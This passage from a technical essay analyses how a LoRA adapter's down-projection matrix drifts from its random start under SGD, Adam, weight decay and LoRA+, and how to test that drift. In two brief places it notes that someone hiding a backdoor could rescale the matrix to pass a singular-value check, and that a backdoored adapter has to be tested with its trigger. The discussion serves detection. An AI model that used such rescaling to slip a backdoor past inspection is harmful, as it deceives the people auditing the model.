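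This rule is weaker for A than for a full weight matrix. A has only r singular values, too few at low rank to fit a curve to, so it is safer to compare them with those of a thousand simulated random matrices. At rank 1, the only singular value is the length of the row, and a 10 per cent drift at right angles to the row changes it by only half a per cent. At rank 16, a drift shared by all rows must exceed about 6 per cent of their length to produce a singular value outside the range for random matrices. Rotation does not change the singular values, so A would still look random by this test if training turned every row towards a useful input direction but kept the rows perpendicular and equally long.

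The remaining test brings in the inputs. Run the model on suitable text, record what enters the layer, and find the k perpendicular directions in which these inputs vary most. If P is the matrix with these directions as its columns, the share of A's squared length that lies along them is

‖AP‖² / ‖A‖²

For a random A, the share is k/d_in on average, which is 0.39 per cent for k = 16.

*When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) studies how to choose A's starting directions from the layer's inputs. It cautions that directions estimated from a few examples can be unstable, so one needs enough text, and that directions in which the inputs vary strongly are useful only if they also capture the structure of the task. For a classification task, the paper measures this as the share of the difference between classes that lies in the subspace. One can calculate the same share for the row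 space of A and compare it with the chance value, r/d_in.

The table applies all these tests to two hypothetical adapters. In both, every row has drifted by 10 per cent of its length. Each row of the first adapter moved in its own random direction, while all the rows of the second moved along the same direction, which is one of the 16 in which the inputs vary most.

| Measure | A unchanged | Scattered drift | Shared drift | A unrelated to A0 |
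|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cosine with A0 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 | about 0 |
| Relative drift | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| Subspace overlap with A0 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.004 |
| Largest principal angle | 0° | 6° | 22° | about 90° |
| Entries outside the starting limits | none | 2–3% | 2–3% | none |
| Largest singular value | up to 0.61 | up to 0.62 | 0.63 | up to 0.61 |
| Share along the top 16 input directions | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

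The last column describes a fresh random matrix drawn by the same rule. The cosine, the relative drift and the average overlap are nearly the same for scattered and shared drift, although only shared drift looks like learning. The largest angle differs clearly between the two because shared drift changes just one of the 16 dimensions of the row space, a change that the average dilutes. Under shared drift, the alignment with the inputs rises to about three and a half times its chance value, nearly 30 standard deviations above it. This test requires neither A0 nor the seed.

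### Different matrices, same adapter

All tests on the entries of A share a weakness, because the pairs (B, A) and (BG⁻¹, GA) make the same adapter for any invertible r × r matrix G. Multiplying by G can rescale, swap or mix the rows of A. The adapter's behaviour therefore doesn't determine A's entries, row lengths or singular values, though it does determine A's row space if the columns of B are linearly independent.

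This is a minor problem for an adapter that comes straight from training, because A and A0 are in the same coordinates and the cosine between them measures how much training changed A's direction. Two runs from different seeds have no common coordinates, which is why Ban and Ji compared subspaces. Files of unknown history are harder to test, since someone may have compressed or rescaled them. Someone hiding a backdoor could even choose G so that all singular values of GA equal 0.577. The new A would pass the singular-value test, and the adapter would work exactly as before. The principal angles would not change, nor would the alignment of the row space with the inputs, which one can compute by replacing A with Qᵀ in the formula above.

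*W2T* avoids the ambiguity by converting each adapter to a standard form before reading it. One could multiply out BA and take its singular value decomposition, which writes the update as a sum of r parts, each with an output direction u, an input direction v and a strength. The method gets the same result without forming the large matrix:

1. QR decomposition writes a matrix as orthonormal columns times a small triangular matrix. Apply it to both factors: B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
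2. Multiply the small matrices to get M = R_B R_Aᵀ, which is only r × r.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of M. Its singular values are those of BA.
4. Multiply the left singular vectors of M by Q_B and the right ones by Q_A to get the output and input directions of BA.

This took 0.8 milliseconds per update, compared with 73 for the direct route. All pairs (B, A) with the same product give the same result, except for the signs of the vectors and for ties between singular values. A neural network then takes the r parts from every adapted layer as input.

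The standard form made a large difference. In one test, classifiers predicted attributes such as grey hair from the weights of 10,177 image adapters, each trained on pictures of one celebrity. The score was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. *W2T* reached 89.6 per cent, while the best network that read the raw entries of A and B reached 60.7. For adapters trained on one bird photograph each, the scores were 73.7 and 50.4 per cent. For language adapters trained on one text each and labelled with its emotions, they were 61.3 and 51.8 per cent. When the researchers fed raw entries to their own network, its scores on the celebrity adapters fell almost to those of the other raw-entry networks.

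GLNet, an earlier network that handles the ambiguity in its own layers, reached 89.5 per cent on the celebrity adapters, so handling the ambiguity explains almost all of the gain on that collection. In a search for adapters trained on the same task, *W2T* scored much higher on average than the plain cosine between raw weights (65.7 against 35.7 on a ranking score out of 100), but lower for adapters trained on a set of mathematics problems (25.0 against 33.4).

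These results show that BA contains information about the training data, but not that A does. The network received output directions, input directions and strengths together, and the output directions alone could explain much of its success. A version given only the input directions would be more informative, but it would need a careful baseline because B affects those directions too.

Suppose A is frozen and the task depends on one input direction, u. After the first SGD step, the input direction of BA is the projection of u onto the row space of A0. Its cosine with u is about √(r/d_in), or 0.06, which is four times the typical value for a random direction, even though A never changed. The right baseline is therefore adapters trained on the same data with A frozen, rather than random vectors.

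### Testing A by replacing it

Measurements on the weights can't establish whether the drift matters for what the model does. One way to find out is to put A0 back in place of the trained A, leave B as it is, and run the model. This removes (alpha/r)B(A − A0)x from the layer's output. With D = A − A0, and Σ for the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, the size of the removed part relative to the adapter's whole contribution is

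Tr(BDΣDᵀBᵀ) / Tr(BAΣAᵀBᵀ)

In the rank-1 example from the first section, the drift made up 1 per cent of the row's squared length but produced about half of the variance in its output.

If the behaviour persists after A is replaced with A0, it didn't depend on the drift. A may have learned something if the behaviour disappears, but there are other explanations. For example, weight decay might have halved A while B grew to compensate, in which case restoring A0 would double the adapter's output. To allow for this, one can use A·Q0·Q0ᵀ instead of A0, which keeps the part of A that lies within the row space of A0. This preserves any rescaling or mixing of the original rows and removes only the new input directions. One can also add a random matrix as large as the drift D to the trained A. If that does as much damage, the adapter is fragile and the direction of the drift may not matter.

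The other experiment freezes A at A0 and trains a new B from zero on the same data. It shows whether the task needs a trained A at all. The comparison is fair only if the new run has its own well-chosen learning rate. Several random draws of A0 would show how much depends on luck. Together, the two experiments have four possible outcomes:

| A0 put back, B unchanged | B retrained on A0 | Likely explanation |
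|---|---|---|
| Behaviour survives | Behaviour returns | The drift wasn't needed |
| Behaviour disappears | Behaviour returns | The trained B relies on the drift, but a random A would have been enough |
| Behaviour disappears | Behaviour doesn't return | A learned something that the task needs |
| Behaviour survives | Behaviour doesn't return | Retraining failed, since a B that works with A0 exists |

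In the second outcome, someone who knew only that retraining succeeded might wrongly conclude that the trained A was random, and then miss the inputs that the original adapter responds to. This outcome may be common because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a layer's inputs are often redundant.

*LoRA-DA* (2025) analyses LoRA with A frozen as a stand-in for ordinary LoRA, because frozen and trained runs often score similarly. It uses that analysis to choose a better starting value for A from the data, which can help only if some values of A work better than others.

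Neither experiment isolates the information in the trained A. To do so, one can freeze the trained A, reset B to zero, and train B on new examples of the same task. If B then needs fewer examples or reaches a lower loss than it does with A0 or a fresh random matrix, the trained A holds useful information. No published study appears to have run this comparison, or to have replaced the trained A with A0 while keeping the trained B.

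The test should measure the behaviour in question, not an average score. An adapter with a backdoor may answer ordinary questions equally well with either matrix, so one has to test it with and without the trigger.

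## How fast do SGD, Adam and weight decay move the down-projection?

The optimiser strongly affects how far the down-projection A drifts from its random start, A0. The published proofs that A is almost frozen assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but most people train adapters with Adam, which moves A much sooner. The figures in this section are calculated, not measured, and unless stated otherwise they assume a layer with 4,096 inputs, the default uniform starting values and a constant learning rate of 0.0002.

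### Why A is slow under SGD

Hao, Cao and Mou (2024), in *FLORA*, followed both matrices through a whole SGD run. Let η be the learning rate and G_t the full gradient at step t, and take the scaling alpha/r to be 1. Their theorem, which *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* restates as Theorem B.2, gives the two matrices after t steps as

A_t = A0 + ηA0 f_A(t)

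B_t = η f_B(t) A0ᵀ

Both f_A and f_B start at zero, and each step changes them by

f_B(t+1) − f_B(t) = −G_t(I + η f_A(t)ᵀ)

f_A(t+1) − f_A(t) = −η f_B(t)ᵀG_t

where I is the identity matrix. So f_B adds up the gradients, while f_A adds up products of f_B and the gradients, with an extra factor of η, which is why A lags behind the up-projection B early on.

Hao and colleagues assume that the running sum of the gradients never exceeds a fixed size L. They conclude that η f_A stays far below 1 if η is much smaller than 1/L, in which case A0 can stand in for A. Lemma B.1 of the federated paper uses this to write the layer's weights after T steps as

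W_T = W_0 − η(G_0 + G_1 + ... + G_{T−1})A0ᵀA0 + O(η³)

where O(η³) stands for leftover terms that shrink at least as fast as η³. The main term applies the first section's formula for a single SGD step to every step of the run. An earlier paper, *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024), has a lemma for the same setting. *LoRA-GA²* (2026), which chooses A's starting value from the gradients of a trial run, still relies on the small-step approximation.

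The leftover terms are small only in short runs. The lemma holds the number of steps fixed as η shrinks, but people who lower the learning rate often train for longer. Suppose every gradient is the same matrix guvᵀ, where u is a unit output direction, v is a unit input direction and g is the gradient's size. Full fine-tuning would then move the weights a distance σ = ηgT in T steps. If the steps are small, the adapter's response to inputs along v is sinh(2σ)/(2σ) times the value given by the lemma's main term. The excess is 6 per cent at σ = 0.3 and 81 per cent at σ = 1. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves σ, and therefore the error, unchanged.

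The bound on f_A also needs a stronger assumption, because gradients can cancel in the running sum while A keeps moving. If the gradient has size g and flips sign at every step, the size of the sum never exceeds g, but f_A grows by about ηg² every two steps and is about twice the theorem's limit by the fourth step. A valid bound uses S, the sum of the gradients' sizes, in which nothing cancels. The relative drift of A is then at most cosh(ηS) − 1, which is 13 per cent when ηS is 0.5 and 54 per cent when it is 1. Gradients from small batches are noisy and partly cancel, so S can be far larger than L, and this bound allows A to move a lot over a long run.

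The theorem does establish that the drift is A0 times another matrix, so SGD can only amplify or recombine what the random start already lets through. In the example with identical gradients, each row's component along v grows by a factor of cosh(σ), and nothing else in A changes. At σ = 1 this component is 54 per cent larger, but the relative drift of the whole matrix is only 0.8 per cent, because a random row has only about 1/64 of its length along v. A can therefore look frozen under SGD while its useful part grows. In the rank-1 example from the first section, the same growth would raise the usable signal from 2.4 to 5.5 per cent of the output's variance. The useful part starts very small, however, and would match the rest of the row only when cosh(σ) reached about 64, at σ = 4.9.

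Hao and colleagues checked their approximation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They attached a rank-8 adapter to the first layer of a simple network and trained it by SGD with a learning rate of 0.01. Training only B gave results close to ordinary LoRA, as the approximation predicts. Drawing a new random projection at every step did much better than both and came close to full training. The test compared performance without measuring A, so A may have stayed still or moved without affecting the results.

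They then built a training method on such fresh projections. On German-to-English translation with the smallest GPT-2 model, it scored 25.4 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations) at rank 256, against 13.4 for LoRA at the same rank and 24.9 without compression. This gap is only weak evidence that LoRA's A failed to learn the best input directions quickly, because LoRA also confines the total weight change to rank 256, while fresh projections let it exceed that rank.

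The federated paper uses its lemma to justify freezing A and redrawing it in each round of training. It calculates that a gradient projected through a Gaussian A0 has a signal-to-noise ratio of r/(d_in + 1). At rank 16 with 4,096 inputs, that is 0.004, so the random error has about 256 times the energy of the signal. The paper also accepts, citing earlier work, that freezing A permanently at its starting value lowers accuracy. If ordinary training leaves A almost frozen, freezing it completely should make little difference, unless a small drift matters or the runs that lost accuracy fall outside the lemma's conditions. Both could be true. The paper's own experiments use AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, while the lemma covers only SGD.

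The theory of very wide networks offers another argument for a constant A. The neural tangent kernel measures how similar the gradients of a network's output are for two inputs, and in an infinitely wide network it doesn't change during training. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show that the kernel of a LoRA layer contains AᵀA. They reason that a constant kernel requires a constant A, which would explain why freezing A often does no harm. The argument applies to an idealised limit, and they acknowledge that LoRA's weights do change in real fine-tuning.

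### Adam removes most of the delay

Call Adam's running averages m for the gradient and v for the squared gradient. After correcting both for their start at zero, Adam moves each parameter against the gradient by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that prevents division by zero. A constant factor in the gradients cancels between m and √v, so a small B holds A back much less than under SGD.

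The down-projection A first moves at the second step. With Adam's usual settings, each entry then moves by about 0.74 times the learning rate, however small its gradient is. After that, A's steps can briefly exceed the learning rate, because A's gradient grows with B and Adam's average of past squared gradients lags behind. If B grows steadily in one direction, A's steps reach about 1.6 times the learning rate by step 100.

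The entries of A then move roughly as fast as those of B, but A looks more stable because its entries start at full size, while B's start at zero. Ten steps of 0.0002 in the same direction take an entry of B from zero to 0.002 but change a typical entry of A by about a fifth. Early on, A's movement has little effect on the model because B is small. Thinking Machines points out that the effect increases as B grows, so the effective learning rate rises during training even when the nominal rate is constant. This would explain Thinking Machines' preliminary observation that the best LoRA learning rate is about 15 times the best rate for full fine-tuning in runs of under roughly 100 steps, but about 10 times in longer ones.

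### Two numbers instead of four

A learning rate alone doesn't determine how quickly training replaces A0. Thinking Machines lists four settings that matter: alpha, the starting scale of A's entries (init_A), the learning rate of A (LR_A) and the learning rate of B (LR_B). It then shows that two of the four are redundant under Adam with ε = 0. Pick any positive numbers p and q, and make these changes together:

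- divide alpha by pq
- multiply init_A and LR_A by p
- multiply LR_B by q

The model learns in exactly the same way. Suppose that at some step A is p times as large as in the original run and B is q times as large, which is true at the start because B is zero. The product BA is then pq times as large, but alpha is pq times smaller, so the layer's output and the full gradient G are unchanged. The gradient of A, (alpha/r)BᵀG, is p times smaller, but Adam's step size doesn't depend on the gradient's scale, so the step in A is p times larger because LR_A is. By the same reasoning, B's step is q times larger, so both ratios still hold at the next step. With a nonzero ε, one has to rescale ε along with the gradients, and weight decay would also need adjusting because its strength depends on the learning rate.

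Two combinations of the settings don't change under this rescaling, so they determine how training goes. The first is alpha × init_A × LR_B, which sets the size of the first changes to the layer. LR_A is absent because A's movement has no effect while B is zero. The second is

init_A / LR_A

which is a number of steps. Since each step moves an entry of A by roughly LR_A, this is about how many steps in a consistent direction it takes to transform A. Two adapters with the same ratio lose their starting values at the same pace, even if one has entries and steps ten times as large. Papers that report only a learning rate, or only the absolute distance from A0, therefore don't say how much of A0 survived. The ratio also shows why LoRA+, which gives B a higher learning rate than A, and a larger alpha can both keep A near its start. They let the user reach the same size of update with a smaller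 LR_A.

### How many steps replace A0

With 4,096 inputs, A's entries start with a standard deviation of about 0.009. At a learning rate of 0.0002, an entry that moves in the same direction at every step travels one standard deviation in about 45 steps (init_A/LR_A) and the distance from zero to the edge of the starting range in 78.

Noisy gradients often push an entry first one way and then the other. If the signs are random, the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, and one standard deviation takes about 2,000 steps instead of 45. After N such steps the expected cosine similarity with A0 is about

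1 / √(1 + N(LR_A/init_A)²)

When an entry's steps all go the same way, N² replaces N. Both formulas assume that the direction of the drift is unrelated to A0 and that each step is the size of the learning rate. The table adds an intermediate case in which 55 per cent of an entry's steps go one way and 45 per cent go the other.

| Steps | Random signs | 55 to 45 split | Always the same sign |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
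| 45 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.04 | less than 0.01 |

The slight bias in the middle column is barely visible after 100 steps but dominates after 1,000, because consistent movement grows in proportion to the number of steps, while noise grows only with the square root. Long runs are therefore hard to predict from short ones. After 100 steps the two runs are at 0.98 and 0.95, which most people would call the same result, but they are far apart by 1,000.

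The random-sign column fits Ban and Ji's short runs, in which A's row space changed very little. If those runs used Adam with the default initialization and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, updates with random signs would give a cosine of 0.96 after 70 steps and 0.93 after 140, while updates that always had the same sign would have brought it below 0.4. However, the updates might not keep cancelling over 10,000 steps.

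A can also have a low cosine with A0 without having learned anything. After 10,000 random-sign steps, A would be about 2.4 times its original length and mostly unrelated to A0, but training would only have replaced one set of random numbers with another. The new numbers would probably lean towards the directions in which the inputs vary most, as they would after training on shuffled answers.

Liang and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether it matters that A0 survives. They fine-tuned BERT-large, an older text model with 1,024-dimensional layers, for up to 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00003. They set the starting variance to 1/d_in times a factor from 0.001 to 2 (the usual factor is 1/3). Accuracy after training on clean data stayed stable across this range.

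If the experiment used Adam at a constant learning rate, the usual initialization gives an init_A/LR_A of about 600 steps, and 10,000 random-sign steps would leave a cosine of 0.99 between A and its starting value, A0. The smallest initialization gives 33 steps and a cosine of 0.31. The runs would then range from adapters that kept A0 to adapters that mostly lost it, with no clear difference in accuracy. The smallest initialization also makes the first updates about 18 times smaller, so the experiment changed both numbers that Thinking Machines identified. The results suggest that keeping or losing A0 matters little for accuracy on simple classification tasks, but not that the trained A matrices were equally informative.

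Liang and colleagues had expected the starting variance to affect how well LoRA resists randomly mislabelled training data, but it made little difference. They suggest that training changes the weights so much that the starting values no longer have much influence on the kernel. That explanation fits a small init_A/LR_A, although they don't report how far A moved.

### What changes the estimate

Most training runs lower the learning rate over time. The sum of the learning rates then replaces N × LR_A if every step has the same sign, and the sum of their squares replaces N × LR_A² if the signs are random. Linear decay to zero halves the first sum and cuts the second to a third, so 10,000 random-sign steps would leave a cosine of 0.62 instead of 0.41. With cosine decay, it would be 0.59. A brief warm-up makes little difference unless the run is short.

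Over a long run, a noisy walk with momentum, the averaging of past gradients in m, travels as far as one with independent steps of full size. With the usual setting, pure noise produces steps of only about 0.23 times the learning rate. But each gradient stays in the average for several steps, so neighbouring steps tend to point the same way, which makes up for their smaller size.

Adam's constant ε halves the step when a gradient is the same size as ε, and for smaller gradients Adam behaves more like SGD. The default of 10⁻⁸ is usually far too small to matter. A total gradient of size 1 spread evenly over 40 million adapter parameters comes to about 0.00016 per parameter, and even the much smaller early gradients of A would normally exceed 10⁻⁸. Raising ε to 0.0001 would slow A noticeably, especially at the start. Gradient clipping, which scales down gradients above a chosen size, does little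 to slow A, and neither does a small B, because a constant reduction in the gradients cancels out of Adam's step.

Layer width also matters because A starts with smaller entries in wider layers. In Llama-3.1 8B, the last matrix of each feed-forward block has 14,336 inputs, so A's entries start with a standard deviation of 0.0048 and init_A/LR_A falls to 24 steps. Random-sign steps would bring the cosine to 0.61 after 1,000 steps and 0.23 after 10,000, compared with 0.82 and 0.41 in a layer with 4,096 inputs. A study that adapts only the attention layers could therefore find A closer to its start than one that adapts every layer of the same model.

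Rounding can have the opposite effect and keep A from moving. Half of A's starting entries lie between 0.0078 and 0.0156, where neighbouring values in the 16-bit format bfloat16 are about 0.00006 apart. If the software stores A in this format and the learning rate is 0.00002, each step is less than half that gap, so rounding undoes it. B would still learn because it starts at zero, where the gaps are much smaller. Many training programs avoid the problem by keeping the trained weights in a 32-bit format, but when A hasn't moved at a small learning rate, rounding may be the only reason.

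### Weight decay

AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient. At each step it multiplies every entry of A by 1 − LR_A × λ, where λ is the decay setting, and then makes the usual Adam step. People call this decoupled decay. On its own it shrinks A after N steps to

(1 − LR_A × λ)^N × A0

Weight decay shrinks A without changing its direction. Over 10,000 steps, A shrinks by 2 per cent at λ = 0.01 and 18 per cent at λ = 0.1.

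When A is also moving, weight decay changes its direction slightly. Decay has been shrinking the starting values, A0, since the first step but has barely shrunk recent updates, so A0 gradually becomes a smaller share of A. After 10,000 random-sign steps, a decay of 0.1 would lower the cosine between A and A0 from 0.41 to 0.38, while a decay of 0.01 would leave it at 0.41.

The older method, an L2 penalty, adds a term proportional to the squared size of the weights to the loss. This is equivalent to decoupled decay under SGD but not under Adam, because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient together with the loss gradient. At the first step, A's gradient from the loss is zero, so Adam rescales the penalty's gradient alone. This moves every entry towards zero by the full learning rate, however weak the penalty is.

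Where the loss gradient stays small compared with the penalty, entries of typical size reach zero in about 45 steps instead of losing a few per cent over thousands of steps. With λ = 0.01, the penalty contributes about 0.00009 to the gradient of a typical entry, not far below the 0.00016 calculated above for an ordinary loss gradient. So "Adam with weight decay" can describe two very different treatments of A0, and it is necessary to know which one the software used.

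### The balance between A and B

SGD with very small steps ties the sizes of the two matrices together. Mathematicians call the limit of infinitely small steps gradient flow. If both matrices have the same learning rate, AAᵀ and BᵀB change at the same rate,

−(alpha/r)(BᵀGAᵀ + AGᵀB)

so their difference stays constant. Since B starts at zero, this gives

AAᵀ − BᵀB = A0A0ᵀ

throughout training. The balance law limits how long A can stay near A0. It implies that A's squared length equals A0's plus B's. Once B is half as long as A0, A must be at least 12 per cent longer than it was, and once B is as long as A0, at least 41 per cent longer. Under gradient flow, therefore, a motionless A goes together with a small B.

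Anyone with an adapter file can check the law without knowing A0. Under the default initialization, A0A0ᵀ is close to a third of the identity matrix, so AAᵀ − BᵀB should be too if the law holds. At rank 16, the squared Frobenius norm of A minus that of B should be about 5.3.

Adam doesn't obey the law, because it rescales the gradients of A and B separately and entry by entry. Under gradient flow, AAᵀ equals BᵀB plus A0A0ᵀ, so B's spectral norm can't exceed A's. Yet Thinking Machines found that B ended its full supervised runs with the larger spectral norm (see the first section), a sign that the law failed there. Ordinary SGD with large steps also departs from the law, but only by an amount proportional to the square of the learning rate. Adam seems the more likely cause, since Thinking Machines built its analysis of LoRA training around it. Thinking Machines doesn't report how far A turned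 from A0, and the norms aren't enough to work it out.

Under gradient flow, an L2 penalty on both matrices makes the imbalance AAᵀ − BᵀB shrink exponentially towards zero instead of staying at A0A0ᵀ. If it reaches zero, the two matrices have the same singular values and A keeps only the input directions that the adapter uses, so its row space reflects what the adapter learned. Decay on its own would shrink all of A equally, but the gradient of the loss keeps restoring the parts that the task needs, so only the rest decays away.

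Weight decay removes the imbalance slowly at ordinary settings. For SGD with a learning rate of 0.0002, 96 per cent of the imbalance would remain after 10,000 steps at λ = 0.01, and 67 per cent at λ = 0.1. Even at λ = 0.1, removing nine tenths of it would take about 58,000 steps. For most fine-tuning runs, weight decay is therefore a much weaker reason than Adam's steps to doubt that A stays near its random start.

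Many pairs of matrices give the same adapter, and the balance law and the penalty each favour a different pair. Shi and colleagues prove a related result for linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. The training procedure determines which invertible map the final layer has to undo, and therefore whether separate runs place the same inputs at the same distances from one another. Their tests confirmed the main predictions in these models, but several of the predictions failed in trained networks that don't meet the theorem's conditions. Similarly, the balance law may not hold outside gradient flow.

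### Telling the causes apart

A final cosine can't show which of these processes moved A. Three quantities recorded during training would narrow it down.

| Cause | Cosine with A0 | Length of A | AAᵀ − BᵀB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with small steps | stays high while B is small | rises with B's length | stays at A0A0ᵀ |
| Decoupled decay alone | stays at 1 | falls slowly | shrinks slowly |
| Adam, random signs | falls slowly, then substantially | rises | leaves A0A0ᵀ |
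| Adam, consistent signs | falls within tens or hundreds of steps | rises quickly | leaves A0A0ᵀ |

A moves in both Adam rows, but only consistent signs suggest that the data pulled it in a particular direction. To tell the two cases apart, one can train two adapters from the same A0 on the same data in different orders, then measure the cosine between their drifts, A − A0. If the drift is noise from the batches, the cosine should be near 0. With the 55 to 45 split in the earlier table, and the same preferred signs in both runs, the cosine would be about 0.5 after 100 steps and 0.91 after 1,000.

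## Do larger learning rates or LoRA+ ratios make the down-projection learn?

Under Adam, a higher learning rate for the down-projection A replaces its random start, A0, sooner, but a higher rate for the up-projection B alone leaves A's steps about the same size. LoRA+ gives B the higher rate. In the theory behind it, A moves too much when the two matrices share a large rate. The theory is easy to misread as a claim that A fails to learn when the rates are equal, but its claim is narrower. The worked examples below are again calculations, for a layer with 4,096 inputs and the default uniform start unless stated otherwise.

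### The argument for two learning rates

Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *LoRA+*, ask what happens to LoRA training as a model's width n, the number of inputs and outputs of a layer, grows without limit while the rank stays fixed. They assume that the entries of each input x keep an ordinary size, around 1. Leaving out the factor alpha/r, one training step changes the adapter's output BAx by

BΔAx + ΔBAx + ΔBΔAx

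where ΔA and ΔB are the steps in the two matrices. BΔAx is the change if only A moves, ΔBAx is the change if only B moves, and ΔBΔAx is the extra effect of moving both.

In this theory, feature learning means the adapter's output changes by an amount that neither vanishes nor explodes as n grows. *Efficient* feature learning means BΔAx and ΔBAx each meet that condition, so both matrices contribute, while Ax and BAx stay bounded. The definition concerns only the size of the changes, so A could meet it without learning anything useful about the task.

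Each Adam step changes every entry by about the learning rate, but the changes to A add up in Ax. When training on one example, each row of A's gradient is a multiple of x, so the signs of Adam's step in that row either all match those of x or are all opposite. The changes to the row's n entries then all push the corresponding entry of Ax in the same direction, and one step changes it by about nη_A, where η_A is A's learning rate. B starts at zero, so after one step its entries are about as large as its own learning rate, η_B. BΔAx therefore has a size of about nη_Aη_B.

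All the terms have the right size if η_A shrinks as 1/n and η_B stays constant, so the recommended ratio η_B/η_A is proportional to n. No shared rate η works. With a single rate, BΔAx has size nη², so η must be about 1/√n to keep it from vanishing, but Ax then grows as √n. At a shared rate of 1/n, Ax stays bounded, but B is so small that the changes in the output shrink as 1/n. The paper calls its proof intuitive rather than rigorous.

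So in the theory, A still changes when the two learning rates are equal. At a shared rate of 1/√n, its features change too much. At 1/n, they change by an ordinary amount, as under the LoRA+ scaling, but the adapter has little effect because B is small. The paper does say that the model would act as if A were fixed if BΔAx vanished, but this concerns A's effect on the output, not its distance from A0.

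In the regime that LoRA+ recommends, A could look almost unchanged when drift is measured, even though training had already altered what it passes to B. At a learning rate of 1/n, or 0.00024, one Adam step moves a row of A by 2.7 per cent of its length, which leaves a cosine similarity of 0.9996 with the starting row. If the entries of the input x follow a standard normal distribution, the same step changes the row's output on x by about 0.80, while its typical starting output is 0.58. Real batches mix many inputs, so A's step lines up less well with any one of them and changes the output on it by less.

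### Does a higher rate for B slow A down?

Thinking Machines seems to suggest the opposite, that LoRA+ raises init_A/LR_A and so makes A change over a longer timescale. The ratio rises only if one also lowers the learning rates to keep the layer's first updates the same size, because raising B's rate alone leaves init_A/LR_A unchanged. Thinking Machines describes this step for a larger alpha and presumably assumes it for LoRA+ too.

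The table shows three ways to reach a LoRA+ ratio of 16 from a shared learning rate of 0.0002. The cosines are calculated assuming that the signs of A's steps are random.

| Change | Rate of A | Rate of B | First updates to the layer | Product of the two rates | init_A/LR_A | Cosine of A with A0 after 1,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (equal rates) | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 1 | 1 | 45 steps | 0.82 |
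| Raise B's rate | 0.0002 | 0.0032 | × 16 | × 16 | 45 steps | 0.82 |
| Raise B's rate, lower A's | 0.00005 | 0.0008 | × 4 | 1 | 180 steps | 0.98 |
| Lower A's rate | 0.0000125 | 0.0002 | 1 | × 1/16 | 722 steps | 0.999 |

The product of A's and B's learning rates sets the size of BΔAx early in training, so the same LoRA+ ratio can strengthen A's influence on the output, weaken it or leave it unchanged. Readers therefore can't tell what happened to A from a paper that reports only the ratio.

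When only B's learning rate rises, A moves much less by the time B reaches a given size, although it moves equally far in the same number of steps. Suppose a task needs B's entries to reach 0.0064 and all steps go in the same direction. At equal rates this takes 32 steps, during which A's entries move by up to 0.0064, or 71 per cent of their starting standard deviation. With B's rate 16 times higher, it takes two steps, and A's entries move by at most 0.0004, or 4 per cent.

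The two accounts therefore don't conflict. The LoRA+ theory concerns whether A's steps still affect the output in very wide layers, while Thinking Machines considers how soon A moves away from A0 when the updates to the layer are equally large. A LoRA+ run can keep A closer to A0 than an ordinary run does and still make A's small movements affect the output more.

### What the LoRA+ experiments found

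The main experiments used AdamW and tried a grid of learning rates for A and B. The table compares the best result overall with the best result at equal or nearly equal rates. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, in SST-2 whether a film review is positive, and in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question. The MMLU row gives Llama-7b's scores on the MMLU exam after training on 100,000 examples from Flan-v2, a collection of instructions.

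| Model and test | Best at similar rates | Best overall |
|---|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa-base, MNLI | 85.6 | 86.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, QQP | 88.5 | 89.1 |
| RoBERTa-base, SST-2 | 94.0 | 94.7 |
| RoBERTa-base, QNLI | 90.9 | 92.1 |
| GPT-2, MNLI | 81.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-2, QQP | 87.9 | 88.4 |
| Llama-7b, MMLU | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Llama-7b, MNLI | 90.1 | 90.2 |

The overall best score was chosen from more combinations, which favours it slightly. But RoBERTa's scores varied by only about 0.1 points between seeds, so most of its gains, though small, are probably real. The paper reports a larger benefit in speed, with RoBERTa reaching the same accuracy on MNLI in as few as half the steps.

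The best ratios were far below n, which is roughly 700 for GPT-2 and 4,000 for Llama. RoBERTa did best at about 4 to 8 with the default start, and Llama at about 2 to 4. The often-quoted ratio of 16 comes from RoBERTa runs in which A started at zero and B at random. The Llama run behind the MMLU row also started that way. These runs can't show whether A leaves a random start.

A small synthetic network gives a more extreme case. Its best rates were 2.78 for B and 0.000129 for A, compared with 0.0215 for the best shared rate. (The caption gives the larger value to A, but the plotted ranges fit only the reverse.) B's rate was 129 times higher than the best shared rate and A's was 167 times lower, while the product of the two rates hardly changed. This resembles the row of the first table in which B's rate rises and A's falls. The network was trained by plain gradient descent, so we can't tell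 from A's low rate alone how far A moved, and the LoRA+ paper doesn't report A's distance from A0 in any experiment.

### Random A against random B

In a second paper, *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024), Hayou, Ghosh and Yu kept a single learning rate and compared the usual initialization (A random, B zero) with the reverse. They also relaxed the earlier definition of stability to let Ax grow, as long as the adapter's output stayed bounded.

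Under this definition, the usual start allows shared rates up to about 1/√n. At that rate, both matrices contribute to the output, so a shared rate is efficient after all, but Ax grows as √n, a problem termed "internal instability". The reversed start allows rates only up to about 1/n, because B is at full size from the first step and any change in Ax reaches the output undiminished. At that rate, B barely changes in a very wide layer, and A does nearly all the learning.

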